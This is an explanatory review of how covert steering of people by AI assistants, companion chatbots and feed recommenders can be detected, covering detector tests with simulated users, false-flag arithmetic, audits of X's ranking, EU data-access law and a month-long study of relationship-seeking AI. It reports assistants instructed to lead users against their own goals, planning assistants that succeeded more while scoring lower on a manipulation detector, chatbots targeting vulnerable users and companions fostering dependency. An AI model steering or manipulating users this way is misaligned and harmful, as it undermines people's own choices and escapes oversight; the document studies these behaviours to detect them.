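The published results on the fixed-point audit compare only steered and unsteered players.

In chat experiments, a conversation on an unrelated topic makes a good negative control. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people to rate a claim such as "Social media are making people stupid". Some then discussed an unrelated question, such as whether dogs are better than cats, and rated the first claim again, so arguments about the claim could not have caused any change in their ratings. Shen and colleagues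 had no such group to measure random fluctuation in their participants' ratings. This fluctuation can be small. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with voice conversations, the control group's opinions before and after had a correlation of 0.94.

Changes that result from honest influence are harder to include because the experimenter has to create them. Sabour and colleagues tested a neutral assistant that produced some by giving good advice. A steering detector should not flag these conversations.

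### A test with simulated users

Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025), in *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, tested a detector on eight kinds of decision, from what to eat for lunch to whether to report unethical behaviour at work. The language models Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o generated the conversations between users and assistants, and language models also did the detecting. Each kind of decision had 815 conversations with a benign assistant and 184 with a malicious one, which had instructions to lead the user to a decision that contradicted the user's own goals.

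The detector first summarised what each speaker seemed to intend, then judged whether the conversation was manipulative. It missed 73% of the malicious assistants when it had to answer yes or no, but only 20% when it gave a score from 0 to 10 with a cut-off of 2. Pi and colleagues report that this cut-off performed best. If they chose it using the same conversations, the detector would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

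The test includes no honest disagreement. The benign assistants were told to support the user's goals, while the malicious ones worked against those goals, so a detector could have scored well just by flagging any assistant that disagreed with the user. Such a detector might also flag an honest adviser who tells a client not to put her savings into shares. Adding a third group of assistants, instructed to disagree whenever the facts supported it, would show whether the detector can distinguish honest disagreement from malicious behavior.

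Pi and colleagues also let some malicious assistants plan a strategy before the conversation. Simulated users accepted the planners' advice in 14.7% of the shorter conversations, compared with 2.1% for assistants that had not planned. With one more exchange, the figures were 35.8% and 5.6%. Yet the detector gave the planners lower manipulation scores in every kind of decision. Average accuracy can hide this problem if the test contains many clumsy attempts and few skilful ones, so evaluators need to report results separately for each kind of steering.

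### Why most flags can be wrong

A detector with low error rates can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose that 1% of a platform's 10,000 users are steered, and that a detector catches 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 90 of the 100 steered users and 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 people. Only 90 of the 585 flagged users, or about 15%, are steered.

If 20% of users are steered, the same detector flags 1,800 of the 2,000 steered users and 400 of the other 8,000. Now about 82% of the flags are correct. In general,

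share of flags that are correct = s × c / (s × c + (1 − s) × f)

where s is the share of users who are steered, c is the share of steered users that the detector catches, and f is the false-alarm rate. A test bed can estimate c and f. It cannot estimate s for a product, because the experimenter chose how many people to steer.

About 18% of the assistants in Pi and colleagues' experiment were malicious. The table shows what would happen to their detector if only 1% were, with the same error rates:

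| | Malicious assistants caught | False-alarm rate | Flags correct at 18% | Flags correct at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 27% | 0.2% | 96% | 54% |
| Score | 80% | 2.0% | 90% | 29% |
| Score, ethical dilemmas only | 85% | 7.4% | 72% | 10% |

The scoring version looks much better in the experiment, but at 1% most of its flags would be false. The better choice depends on how the flags are used. If someone reads each flagged conversation, false alarms only take up that person's time. A public accusation requires far more certainty.

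Low false-alarm rates are also hard to establish. The scoring version made no false alarms in the 815 benign conversations about technology and privacy. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of almost 0.4% would still have about a 5% chance of making none. At that rate, if 1% of assistants were malicious, about a third of the detector's flags on this topic would be wrong. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a researcher would need about 3,000 benign conversations without a false alarm.

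### Comparing groups instead of flagging people

The detector that was right about only 15% of the users it flagged can still provide good evidence that a system steers people. Suppose the platform randomly assigns some users to a version without the suspected steering. The detector flags 5% of them, all by mistake, and 5.85% of users with the ordinary version. Random assignment makes false alarms about equally common in both groups, so the extra 0.85 percentage points must come from steering or chance.

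With about 11,000 users per group, the comparison would have an 80% chance of finding this difference at the 5% significance level. If the system steered 20% of users, the detector would flag 22% of the group with the ordinary version, and about 60 users per group would give the same chance. The comparison can show that the system steers people, but not which users it steered.

The false-alarm rate has to come from a reference group using the same product at the same time. Suppose an investigator uses the 5% rate from a laboratory test, but the detector's real false-alarm rate in the product is 6%. Even if the product steered nobody, the investigator would conclude that it steered about 1.2% of its users.

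### Can simulated users replace people?

Simulated users make large tests cheap to run and easy to repeat. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 135,000 persuasion attempts per model, which would have been impossible with human participants. The experiment also didn't require any real person to read propaganda.

Whether simulated users are realistic enough depends on what they are used for. *SimulatorArena* (2025) supports using them to rate assistants. It collected 909 conversations in which people used an assistant to learn mathematics or write documents. When it gave simulated users a profile of a person's background and writing style, the simulated ratings of the assistants had a rank correlation of 0.7 with human judgements.

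Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results about how simulated users behave in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They gave 165 customer-service tasks, such as booking a flight, to 451 people and 31 simulators. Of the people's messages, 29% were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% for GPT-4o, one of the simulators. The simulated customers also gave more information at once and complained less when something went wrong. The service agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

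More capable models did not reliably simulate users more realistically. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini about the differences they had found, some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The trial had only 50 tasks, so better instructions might still help.

A simulated user can also write like a person without behaving like one. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), after simulated players of the board game Othello received 14 examples of human messages, the similarity of their writing to human writing rose from 0.88 to 0.97, out of a maximum of 1. The simulations reproduced the pattern found when people asked the assistant for a solution, but not the one found when people thought aloud. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists the checks used in earlier simulations,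 including asking readers whether a person or a model had written a text. A simulated user could pass that check and still react to steering differently from a person.

### How simulated users react to persuasion

Belief change is the more important test here. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) asked eight language models to play people who had posted opinions on a Reddit forum, where posters publicly mark replies that changed their mind. The study used 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not. The models agreed with the real posters barely more often than chance would predict (kappa between 0.08 and 0.18), and GPT-5.5 did best.

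The models erred in different directions. GLM-4.7 rejected about 62% of the replies that had changed the poster's mind, while Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accepted about 75% of those that had not. The same steering system could therefore look weak with one simulator and strong with another. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals, which could make a companion app that relies on such appeals seem less influential than it is.

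The agreement is low partly because one stranger's reaction is hard to predict, and another person might not do much better. But the models agreed with one another considerably more than with the real posters. Because simulators may all make the same mistakes, using several of them is a poor substitute for testing people.

Moore and colleagues found a stranger failure, in which simulated people were sometimes swayed more by repetition than by argument. They compared GPT-5 with a program that only repeated that a claim was true or false. In a conversation about internet censorship, the program moved a simulated person's rating by 89 points out of 100, while GPT-5 moved it by less than one. Among six persuaders, the program ranked first against one kind of ordinary simulated user and second against another. The other five were leading language models.

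They also built a simulated person whose beliefs follow explicit rules. Each argument shifts a small network of related beliefs, and a language model then writes the reply. Repetition came last against this version. Moore and colleagues didn't try repetition on people, but it seems very unlikely to beat most leading models there. A developer who used an ordinary simulated user to look for dangerous persuaders could therefore pick the wrong system.

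The rule-based version is promising but not yet proven. A language model rated its conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, about the same as real conversations (80) and well above those of an ordinary simulated user (65). But when the researchers compared the versions' predictions with what people did, the errors were almost the same.

Simulated users can still help in developing a detector that reads transcripts, because they quickly produce many examples of known steering. But they also change what the assistant writes, as Akbulut and colleagues found with Gemini, so error rates from simulations may not apply to people. A detector that reads choice records uses the simulated person's choices as evidence, so any unrealistic habit directly affects the result. The bandit steerer did worse with people than in simulation, even though its learner model came from real choice records.

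Zhou and colleagues recommend running the broad comparison with simulators, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the conclusions hold. For steering, the tasks repeated with people should also include cases where the simulators disagree. Gausen (2025) argues in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* that automated tests can find influence attempts, but only randomised trials with people can measure the effects. A team at the UK's AI Security Institute, where Gausen works, has studied nearly 100,000 participants, so trials with people can be large with enough funding.

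### From the laboratory to daily life

Human participants do not solve every problem, because an experiment differs from daily life in ways that can bias the result.

Small stakes probably make steering look stronger than it would be for important decisions. Someone choosing an imaginary investment has little reason to check an assistant's claims, but she might ask a friend before moving her real savings. In the policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, participants were not allowed to leave the browser window, because they might have discovered that the non-profits were invented. This also stopped them from checking what Gemini told them. For choices such as which video to watch next, the stakes are small in daily life too, so experiments should overstate steering only slightly.

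Short exposure can bias the result in either direction. A ten-minute experiment misses influence that builds up over months. It can also exaggerate lasting influence by measuring beliefs before they return to normal. Moore and colleagues asked people for a rating after every message. About half barely changed their ratings, while the rest tended to shift early and then drift partly back within the same conversation. A short session also gives a detector little data, so a method that fails on 100 rounds might work on a year of records.

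Payment keeps people in conversations they might otherwise leave, which makes a tedious or pushy assistant look more effective than it is. Paid participants may also guess what the researcher wants and go along with it. But people who take part in many experiments may learn to expect deception, so they could notice steering more often than ordinary users would. People who are asked the same question more than once may try to keep their answers consistent, which would hide some of the change.

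Detection looks easier than it is when the experimenter knows the system's goal. She can test whether people chose one particular book, while an investigator who doesn't know the goal may have to consider every product in a shop. If the investigator tests 1,000 products at the 5% significance level, about 50 will appear to have been promoted even if none were. A stricter threshold can prevent these false positives, but the investigator then needs about three times as many users to find an effect of the same size.

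Test beds that don't include a lasting relationship probably make companion systems look less influential than they are. Gausen describes a month-long randomised experiment with 3,500 people, in which participants sought more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less. A single session could not have shown either trend. But someone who talks to an assistant every day may also notice that it always recommends the same shop, so steering that is covert in a ten-minute experiment may not stay covert for a month.

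### What research ethics rules out

Covert steering is hard to study ethically because informed consent requires telling people what will happen to them, and if they were told everything, the steering would no longer be covert. Researchers usually disclose part of the procedure beforehand and the rest afterwards.

Experiments differ in how much they disclose to participants. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants knew that they were talking to an AI system and that information in the study might be inaccurate. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), participants agreed to talk to a chatbot that mimicked human behaviour, but learned about its conversational strategies only in later interviews. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an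 AI system. A warning can make people more suspicious, so an experiment that gives one may underestimate how well steering works on people who have not been warned.

The debriefing has to undo the deception. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, written information and a compulsory quiz, while Sabour and colleagues told participants the best option in every situation. In the conspiracy study, everyone exposed to possibly false claims completed a corrective debriefing before leaving. Debriefing protects participants, but it prevents researchers from following people for months to see how long undisclosed steering lasts. Some studies let people withdraw their data after the debriefing. If those who feel most manipulated are the most likely to withdraw, the remaining data will make the steering look weaker than it was.

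Limits on harm also determine who can take part. Sabour and colleagues excluded people who reported mental or physical health conditions or were undergoing treatment. This was a sensible precaution, but such people may be among the most vulnerable to steering. A detector could perform very well with healthy volunteers and still miss a system that targets only vulnerable users, like the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained.

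Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, and Pi and colleagues chose simulated users partly for ethical reasons. The most harmful kinds of steering are therefore the most likely to be tested only on simulated users, which are often unrealistic.

One way round this is to steer people towards something harmless or useful, as the fairness-seeking steerer did in the trust game. A detector of reward timing should work equally well whether the target is good or bad, because the timing leaves the same traces in the records. A transcript detector is harder to test this way, because an assistant promoting a good choice can rely on honest reasons, while one promoting a bad choice may have to hide something. Detecting the helpful assistant would therefore be weak evidence that the detector can catch the harmful one.

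## How could steering by a recommender in use be detected?

A recommender in use, such as the system that orders posts on X or videos on TikTok, has a ranking rule that decides what each person sees and in what order. The company has already applied its preferred rule to nearly everyone, so an investigator has to work out what to compare and then find or create that comparison.

The parts of the bandit game have rough counterparts in a feed:

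| | Bandit game | Feed |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Clicking one of two squares | Watching, liking, following, scrolling on or leaving |
| Reward | A smiling face | A post the person enjoys |
| Reward schedule | Which squares pay in each round | Which posts appear, and when |
| Target action | Clicking the steerer's chosen square | Whatever the ranking's training rewards, usually engagement |
| Reference condition | The same rewards in shuffled order | Another ranking, such as newest first |

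A recommender's target is often a mixture of user actions. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

A ranking steers people if it shifts their behaviour towards this target. Other changes it causes, such as those in mood or political views, are side effects unless they in turn raise engagement, as polarisation did in the simulations of user tampering.

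### Where the match fails

The bandit steerer had to keep both squares on the screen and give each of them 25 rewards. A feed chooses from thousands of posts and has neither constraint. It can promote cooking videos by showing more of them, or suppress a topic by never showing it, without any clever timing.

The budget also made steering easier to recognise, because both squares gave rewards equally often and a strong preference for one was therefore suspicious. With a recommender, someone who watches more and more cooking videos may just have found a good supply of them. Comparing assigned with collected rewards doesn't work there either, because a recommender assigns no reward to the posts it leaves out. A fixed-point audit has a similar problem, since nobody knows whether a person who stopped halfway through a video was disappointed.

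Bandit players stayed for all 100 rounds, but people can leave a feed at any moment, which can distort a comparison. Suppose a company puts 1,000 people on each of two rankings. The first drives away the 200 least interested people, and the remaining 800 average 50 minutes a day. On the second, everyone stays and averages 45 minutes. The first ranking looks more engaging if the company counts only current users, but it produces less total use (40,000 minutes a day against 45,000). Researchers avoid this by including everyone they assigned to each ranking and counting zero minutes for those who left.

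### Audits from outside the company

An auditor without access to the company can create artificial accounts, often called sock puppets, and record what the recommender shows them. For example, 200 accounts could watch the same cooking videos for a week, and then a randomly chosen half would start closing the app after five videos. If those accounts began to receive the most popular videos earlier in each session, the ranking would be responding to signs that a user is about to leave. This would reveal a possible means of steering, but the test could not show an effect on people because the accounts have no preferences to change.

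Stravato Emes (2026), in *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See*, warns that small differences in account settings, session length or starting content can lead auditors to quite different conclusions. Recommenders also change continually, so a finding may no longer hold a few months later.

Real users can donate their data by installing a browser extension that records their feed or by using their legal right to request the data a platform holds about them. Such requests often produce poor records. TikTok's data packages, for instance, list a link and a time for each view but don't include the videos, so once a link expires nobody can tell what the person watched. Even a perfect record would show only what the person saw and did under one ranking.

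Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed. In February 2023, they recruited 806 US Twitter users, whose browsers collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like them.

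The differences are in standard deviations, based on how much the answers varied for the chronological tweets. Compared with those tweets, the ones picked by the engagement ranking expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24), and people felt worse about their opponents after reading them (0.17). Participants liked the ranking's choices slightly better overall (0.06), but its political tweets less than the chronological ones (−0.18).

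Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets that each person said they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but almost all of that reduction came from dropping tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A feed based on what people say they want therefore isn't a neutral reference condition.

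The extra hostility looks like a side effect of ranking by engagement. The audit did not measure whether the ranking changed how people used Twitter, but Milli and colleagues cite the company's internal randomised tests, in which the ranked feed made people spend more time on Twitter than the chronological feed did. This is steering in the sense that the ranking changed people's behaviour. It is unclear whether the angry tweets caused the extra time and whether users were aware of the influence.

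### Field experiments on real feeds

Researchers can use a browser extension to change a feed without the platform's help. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, later published in *Science*), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used one that intercepts the feed whenever a participant opens X. A language model checks each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension then moves posts that express at least four of them.

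The researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed the ten-day experiment. After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group, whose feed stayed the same.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs (0.2 to 4.8). The similar size of the two effects is a little surprising, because the first change removed about 91% of people's exposure to such posts and the second added only 23%. The intervals are wide, though, so the true effects may differ in size.

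Piccardi and colleagues say these effects are about as large as three years' change in hostility between the US parties. They measured the effects the day after the experiment, so we don't know how long they last. Anger and sadness changed while people were using the feed but not in the final survey.

About 74% of participants said the extension had no impact on their experience, and the others guessed at changes it had not made. Most people probably did not notice the influence, but the 74% includes the control groups, who had nothing to notice.

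This experiment shows that reordering a feed can change people's feelings without most of them noticing. The researchers chose the goal and the ranking themselves, so the result is not evidence that X steers its users. The reordering had no measurable effect on reposts, likes or time spent. If hostile posts kept people on X, removing nearly all of them should have reduced use, although a small drop could have gone undetected.

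Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested X's own ranking. In 2023, X let users switch between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned active US users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off. These are the effects in percentage points:

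| | Switching it on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are.

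If X's ranking is optimised for engagement, the first row is evidence of steering, and the political changes are better described as a side effect. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while the share from news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%. A ranking optimised only for engagement could produce these differences, since the posts it selected had nearly five times as many likes on average. The experiment can't rule out a political goal, and Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. Participants knew which feed they were using, but not necessarily what it promoted.

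Milli and colleagues had found that people felt worse about their political opponents after reading the tweets the algorithm selected, but switching the algorithm on did not make people significantly more hostile to the other party. Reactions to single posts may therefore not add up to a lasting change, and an audit that relies on them could overstate a feed's influence.

### How many people a comparison needs

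To compare how common a behaviour is in two equal groups, researchers can estimate the number of people they need in each:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is how common the behaviour is and d is the size of the change to be detected. The figure 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size. If half of users open an app after midnight, detecting a 5-point change requires about 1,600 people per group. Detecting a 1-point change requires nearly 40,000 per group, because an effect one fifth as large needs 25 times as many people.

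The researchers need even more people if some participants don't keep to their assigned feed. If 15% of each group used the other group's feed, a true 5-point effect would look like 3.5 points, and the researchers would need about 3,200 people per group.

By this standard, the experiments on X are small. Gauthier and colleagues tested switching the algorithm on with only about 600 people per group, enough to reliably detect changes of roughly 6 to 8 points. Most of the effects they found were smaller. In a study of this size, a true effect of 5 points usually reaches significance only if chance inflates the estimate, so the true effects are probably somewhat smaller than the estimates. The combined index of political attitudes gives firmer evidence (p = 0.004).

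Piccardi and colleagues aimed for a 95% chance of detecting effects of 2 to 2.5 degrees, but their confidence intervals imply that the real chance was 50 to 60%. The two opposite changes to the feed moved people's feelings in opposite directions, which makes the result more credible.

### Holdout groups

Platforms have far more users to compare. A company can randomly assign a small share of its users to a holdout group that gets a different ranking, often for months, while everyone else gets the ordinary one. On a platform with 50 million users, a 1% holdout would contain 500,000 people. The company can log everything they do on the platform without paying them to take part.

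When Twitter introduced its algorithmic feed in 2016, it randomly left about 1% of users on the chronological one and kept them there for years as a control group. Huszár and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter*, compared this group with users on the algorithmic feed and found that the algorithm favoured right-wing content. They measured what the feeds showed people but did not measure whether the ranking changed what people did or believed.

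During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta ran an experiment that measured effects on Facebook and Instagram users. The participants had agreed to take part, so it was not a true holdout. According to a summary by Gauthier and colleagues, replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one reduced engagement but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. The drop in engagement is evidence that the ranking had been steering people towards more use. The political result is harder to interpret because the participants had already spent a long time on the algorithmic feed.

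Switching off a ranking algorithm doesn't undo the influence it has already had. Gauthier and colleagues found that people followed conservative activists after the algorithm showed them the activists' posts, and kept following them after it was switched off. Among people who began on the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm for seven weeks would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts on returning to the chronological feed than those who had stayed on it. This probably explains part of the gap between the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

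A holdout should include new users who get the alternative ranking from the time they join. Comparing them with new users on the ordinary ranking measures the ordinary ranking's whole effect, including the accounts it leads people to follow.

Even then, the holdout group isn't fully isolated. If the ranking rewards angry posts, authors will write more of them, and people in the holdout will see them too. The difference between the groups then understates what the ranking does to the platform as a whole. Assigning entire countries or communities to a ranking can reduce this problem, but it leaves far fewer independent units to compare.

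A holdout also can't show whether the steering was covert unless the company surveys both groups. The company decides which outcomes to examine and whether to publish the results.

### Predicting how preferences would move

Experiments expose people to a ranking before anyone knows its effects. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose predicting these effects first. Their method looks for induced preference shifts, which are changes that a ranking causes in what people like:

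1. Collect records of what earlier rankings showed people and what they chose.
2. Train a neural network to estimate each person's preferences from this history. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the network learns to find ones that would make the person's next choice likely.
3. Let the new ranking make recommendations to simulated users, add their predicted choices to the history and repeat.
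4. Compare the resulting preferences with those that would develop under a trusted ranking.

The comparison takes the items a person is predicted to choose under the new ranking, and values each of them twice:

distance = sum of (value under the new preferences − value under the trusted preferences)

Suppose the new ranking would lead someone to value political videos at 0.9, while a trusted ranking would leave her at 0.5. Each political video she chooses then adds 0.4 to the distance. If she would also have reached 0.9 under the trusted ranking, those videos add nothing.

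Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. A ranking trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, compared with 5.71 for a myopic one. But its recommendations scored −0.08 when judged by users' initial preferences, compared with 1.99 for the myopic ranking. When the researchers penalised distance from trusted preferences during training, engagement fell to 5.28 and the score by initial preferences rose to 6.21. The network's estimates of these scores were not exact, but they were still higher for the penalised ranking than for the unpenalised one.

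The researchers deliberately chose a simulation in which shifting preferences benefits the recommender, so these results don't show how often real rankings shift preferences. The method also needs a correct assumption about how preferences lead to choices, though moderate errors in that assumption did little harm in the simulation. As with the bandit steerer's learner model, the predictions may fail when a new ranking puts people in situations that the old data barely cover.

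The trusted ranking is the reference condition, and choosing it is the hardest part. Carroll and colleagues consider two standards. One is the person's initial preferences, but a recommender trained on this standard alone would be optimized to keep those preferences unchanged. The other is how preferences would develop under random recommendations, which are meant to approximate having no recommender. But on a real platform, most random posts would be irrelevant or in languages the person can't read, so few people would keep using the feed.

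A chronological feed is more realistic, but it contains the accounts that an earlier ranking led people to follow. Carroll and colleagues sensibly combine their two standards with ordinary engagement to avoid relying on any one of them, but this doesn't settle which changes are acceptable. Discovering astronomy through a recommender could produce the same distance as discovering a conspiracy theory, if neither would have happened under the trusted ranking. A large distance is a reason to investigate a ranking before release, but it doesn't prove manipulation.

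### What researchers can obtain under EU law

Outsiders can run few of these comparisons without data from the platforms. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to some of this data from the largest services, those that reach about 10% of the EU population, or 45 million people, each month. The European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of these services in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*.

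*What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes two kinds of access to platform data. Since 2023, Article 40(12) has required platforms to give researchers data that anyone can see on the service, such as public posts. Researchers don't need to belong to an institution or live in the EU, but their work must help identify or understand "systemic risks" in the EU, for example to elections or fundamental rights. Article 40(4) covers non-public data and came fully into effect in October 2025. Researchers apply for this data through a national regulator, which checks whether they qualify.

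Public data can show what people post, but not which posts the ranking put in front of each user. To detect steering, researchers would most need records of what each user saw and did, and the results of the company's own ranking tests. They would have to apply for these under Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives them access to data but does not let them assign users to a different ranking.

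Researchers have had difficulty getting access to public data, particularly at X. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. As of May 2024, X had accepted only 4.7% of applications and had three employees working on them part-time. *Digital Services Act* (2026), from the German outlet Netzpolitik, explains that the Commission's decision treats a wait of more than two months as an unlawful delay and lets eligible researchers collect public data automatically without asking first.

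Researchers have also sued for data. On 17 February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International access to public data until the end of June, for research on the Hungarian elections. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, write that the ruling confirms researchers can sue in the country where they are based.

In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's promises to provide free access, process applications faster and stop prohibiting eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, cautions that the details remain unclear and that only new applications will show whether X keeps these promises.

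The data that platforms provide can be badly incomplete. Stravato Emes cites analyses in which the official research tools omitted about half of the content that Instagram's Explore feed showed people, and a quarter of the videos on TikTok's For You feed. An audit based on these tools could miss the posts that a ranking promotes.

Access to non-public data has barely begun. Most of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, handles most requests. It published guidance in February 2026. The law firm Matheson later wrote in *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act* that the regulator had not yet ordered any platform to hand over data and had reportedly rejected one application. A platform that receives an order can ask for changes, enter mediation or challenge the order in court.

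## How could steering by assistants and companion chat systems in use be detected?

An auditor can count how often a feed shows each post, because the posts already exist. An assistant writes a new reply every time and can answer the same question differently, so one suspicious reply is weak evidence of steering. The auditor needs many conversations that differ only in the feature under test.

An assistant can also spread its influence over many conversations. Suppose a companion app remembers that a user quarrelled with her sister. It brings up the quarrel every few days, sympathises and always takes the user's side. No single conversation looks manipulative, but after a month she may confide in the app instead of her sister. A detector that reads one transcript at a time would probably miss this.

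Attachment to a companion app is poor evidence of steering on its own, because the user may have installed the app hoping to become attached. Players in the bandit task, by contrast, had no reason to want the left-hand square. An audit of a companion app therefore also has to record what users wanted beforehand, such as how much time to spend on it, and compare them with people who used a different version or none.

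### A month with a relationship-seeking AI

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the month-long experiment that Gausen described and reported it in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

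The "steering vector" in the title steers the model, not the person. It is a list of numbers that the researchers add to the values the model computes while processing text. A multiplier, λ, sets the strength. At λ = +1 the model claims feelings and experiences of its own and shows a personal interest in the user, at λ = −1 it avoids all this, and at λ = 0 it behaves as usual. Users can't undo the vector's effect as easily as that of written instructions. In tests where simulated users asked the model to change its style, the vector's effect hardly changed, while models following written instructions largely changed as asked.

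The table compares the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) with the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0), in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Participants' rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
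| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |

In the first conversation, the relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging than the others, but by the twentieth the lead had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose over the month, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between "wanting" and "liking". But the increase in sadness came mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose the AI, so it may be partly a reaction to the end of the study.

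Most of these effects of warmth on attachment peaked at λ = 0.5 and were weaker at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 is at about 0.28, so ordinary assistants are already fairly close to the peak. A third of the participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, so an audit limited to companion apps would miss much of this use.

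Participants clearly noticed when the model remembered them, but its memory had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found it. They also felt that the relationship-seeking versions remembered them better than the others did, even when those versions had no memory. The model's manner was therefore enough to give people a false belief about how the system works. Because people remember their conversations, influence can evidently build up even when the system has no memory.

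Kirk and colleagues classify 23% of the daily users as showing signs of dependency, because these people wanted the AI more over the month while liking it less. This figure means little on its own, because wanting rose for about 68% of people and liking fell for about 41%, so about 28% would fit the description by chance if the two were unrelated. The randomised comparison is better evidence. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more fitted the description. When the conversations were also personal, there was one more for every 11 people.

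The researchers also measured behavior directly, rather than through self-report, by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI at the end. About 44% did, but participants who talked to relationship-seeking versions were not significantly more likely to do so than those who talked to relationship-avoiding ones. The odds were twice as high after a month as after a single session, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the month-long or single-session study.

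Relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on emotional or social health over the month. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on emotional health was −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, which rules out a large average effect. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy.

Two features of the study's design limit what it can show about steering. Every participant talked to an AI at least once, so the study had no comparison group without AI. The researchers also paid people to talk for a few minutes each weekday, so they could not test whether a warmer AI leads people to use it more, which is the expected target action of a system trained for engagement.

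### When the user says goodbye

When users say goodbye, they state what they want to do next, information that auditors usually can't get from choice records. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three sets of chat records. They then examined how six popular companion apps reply to farewells.

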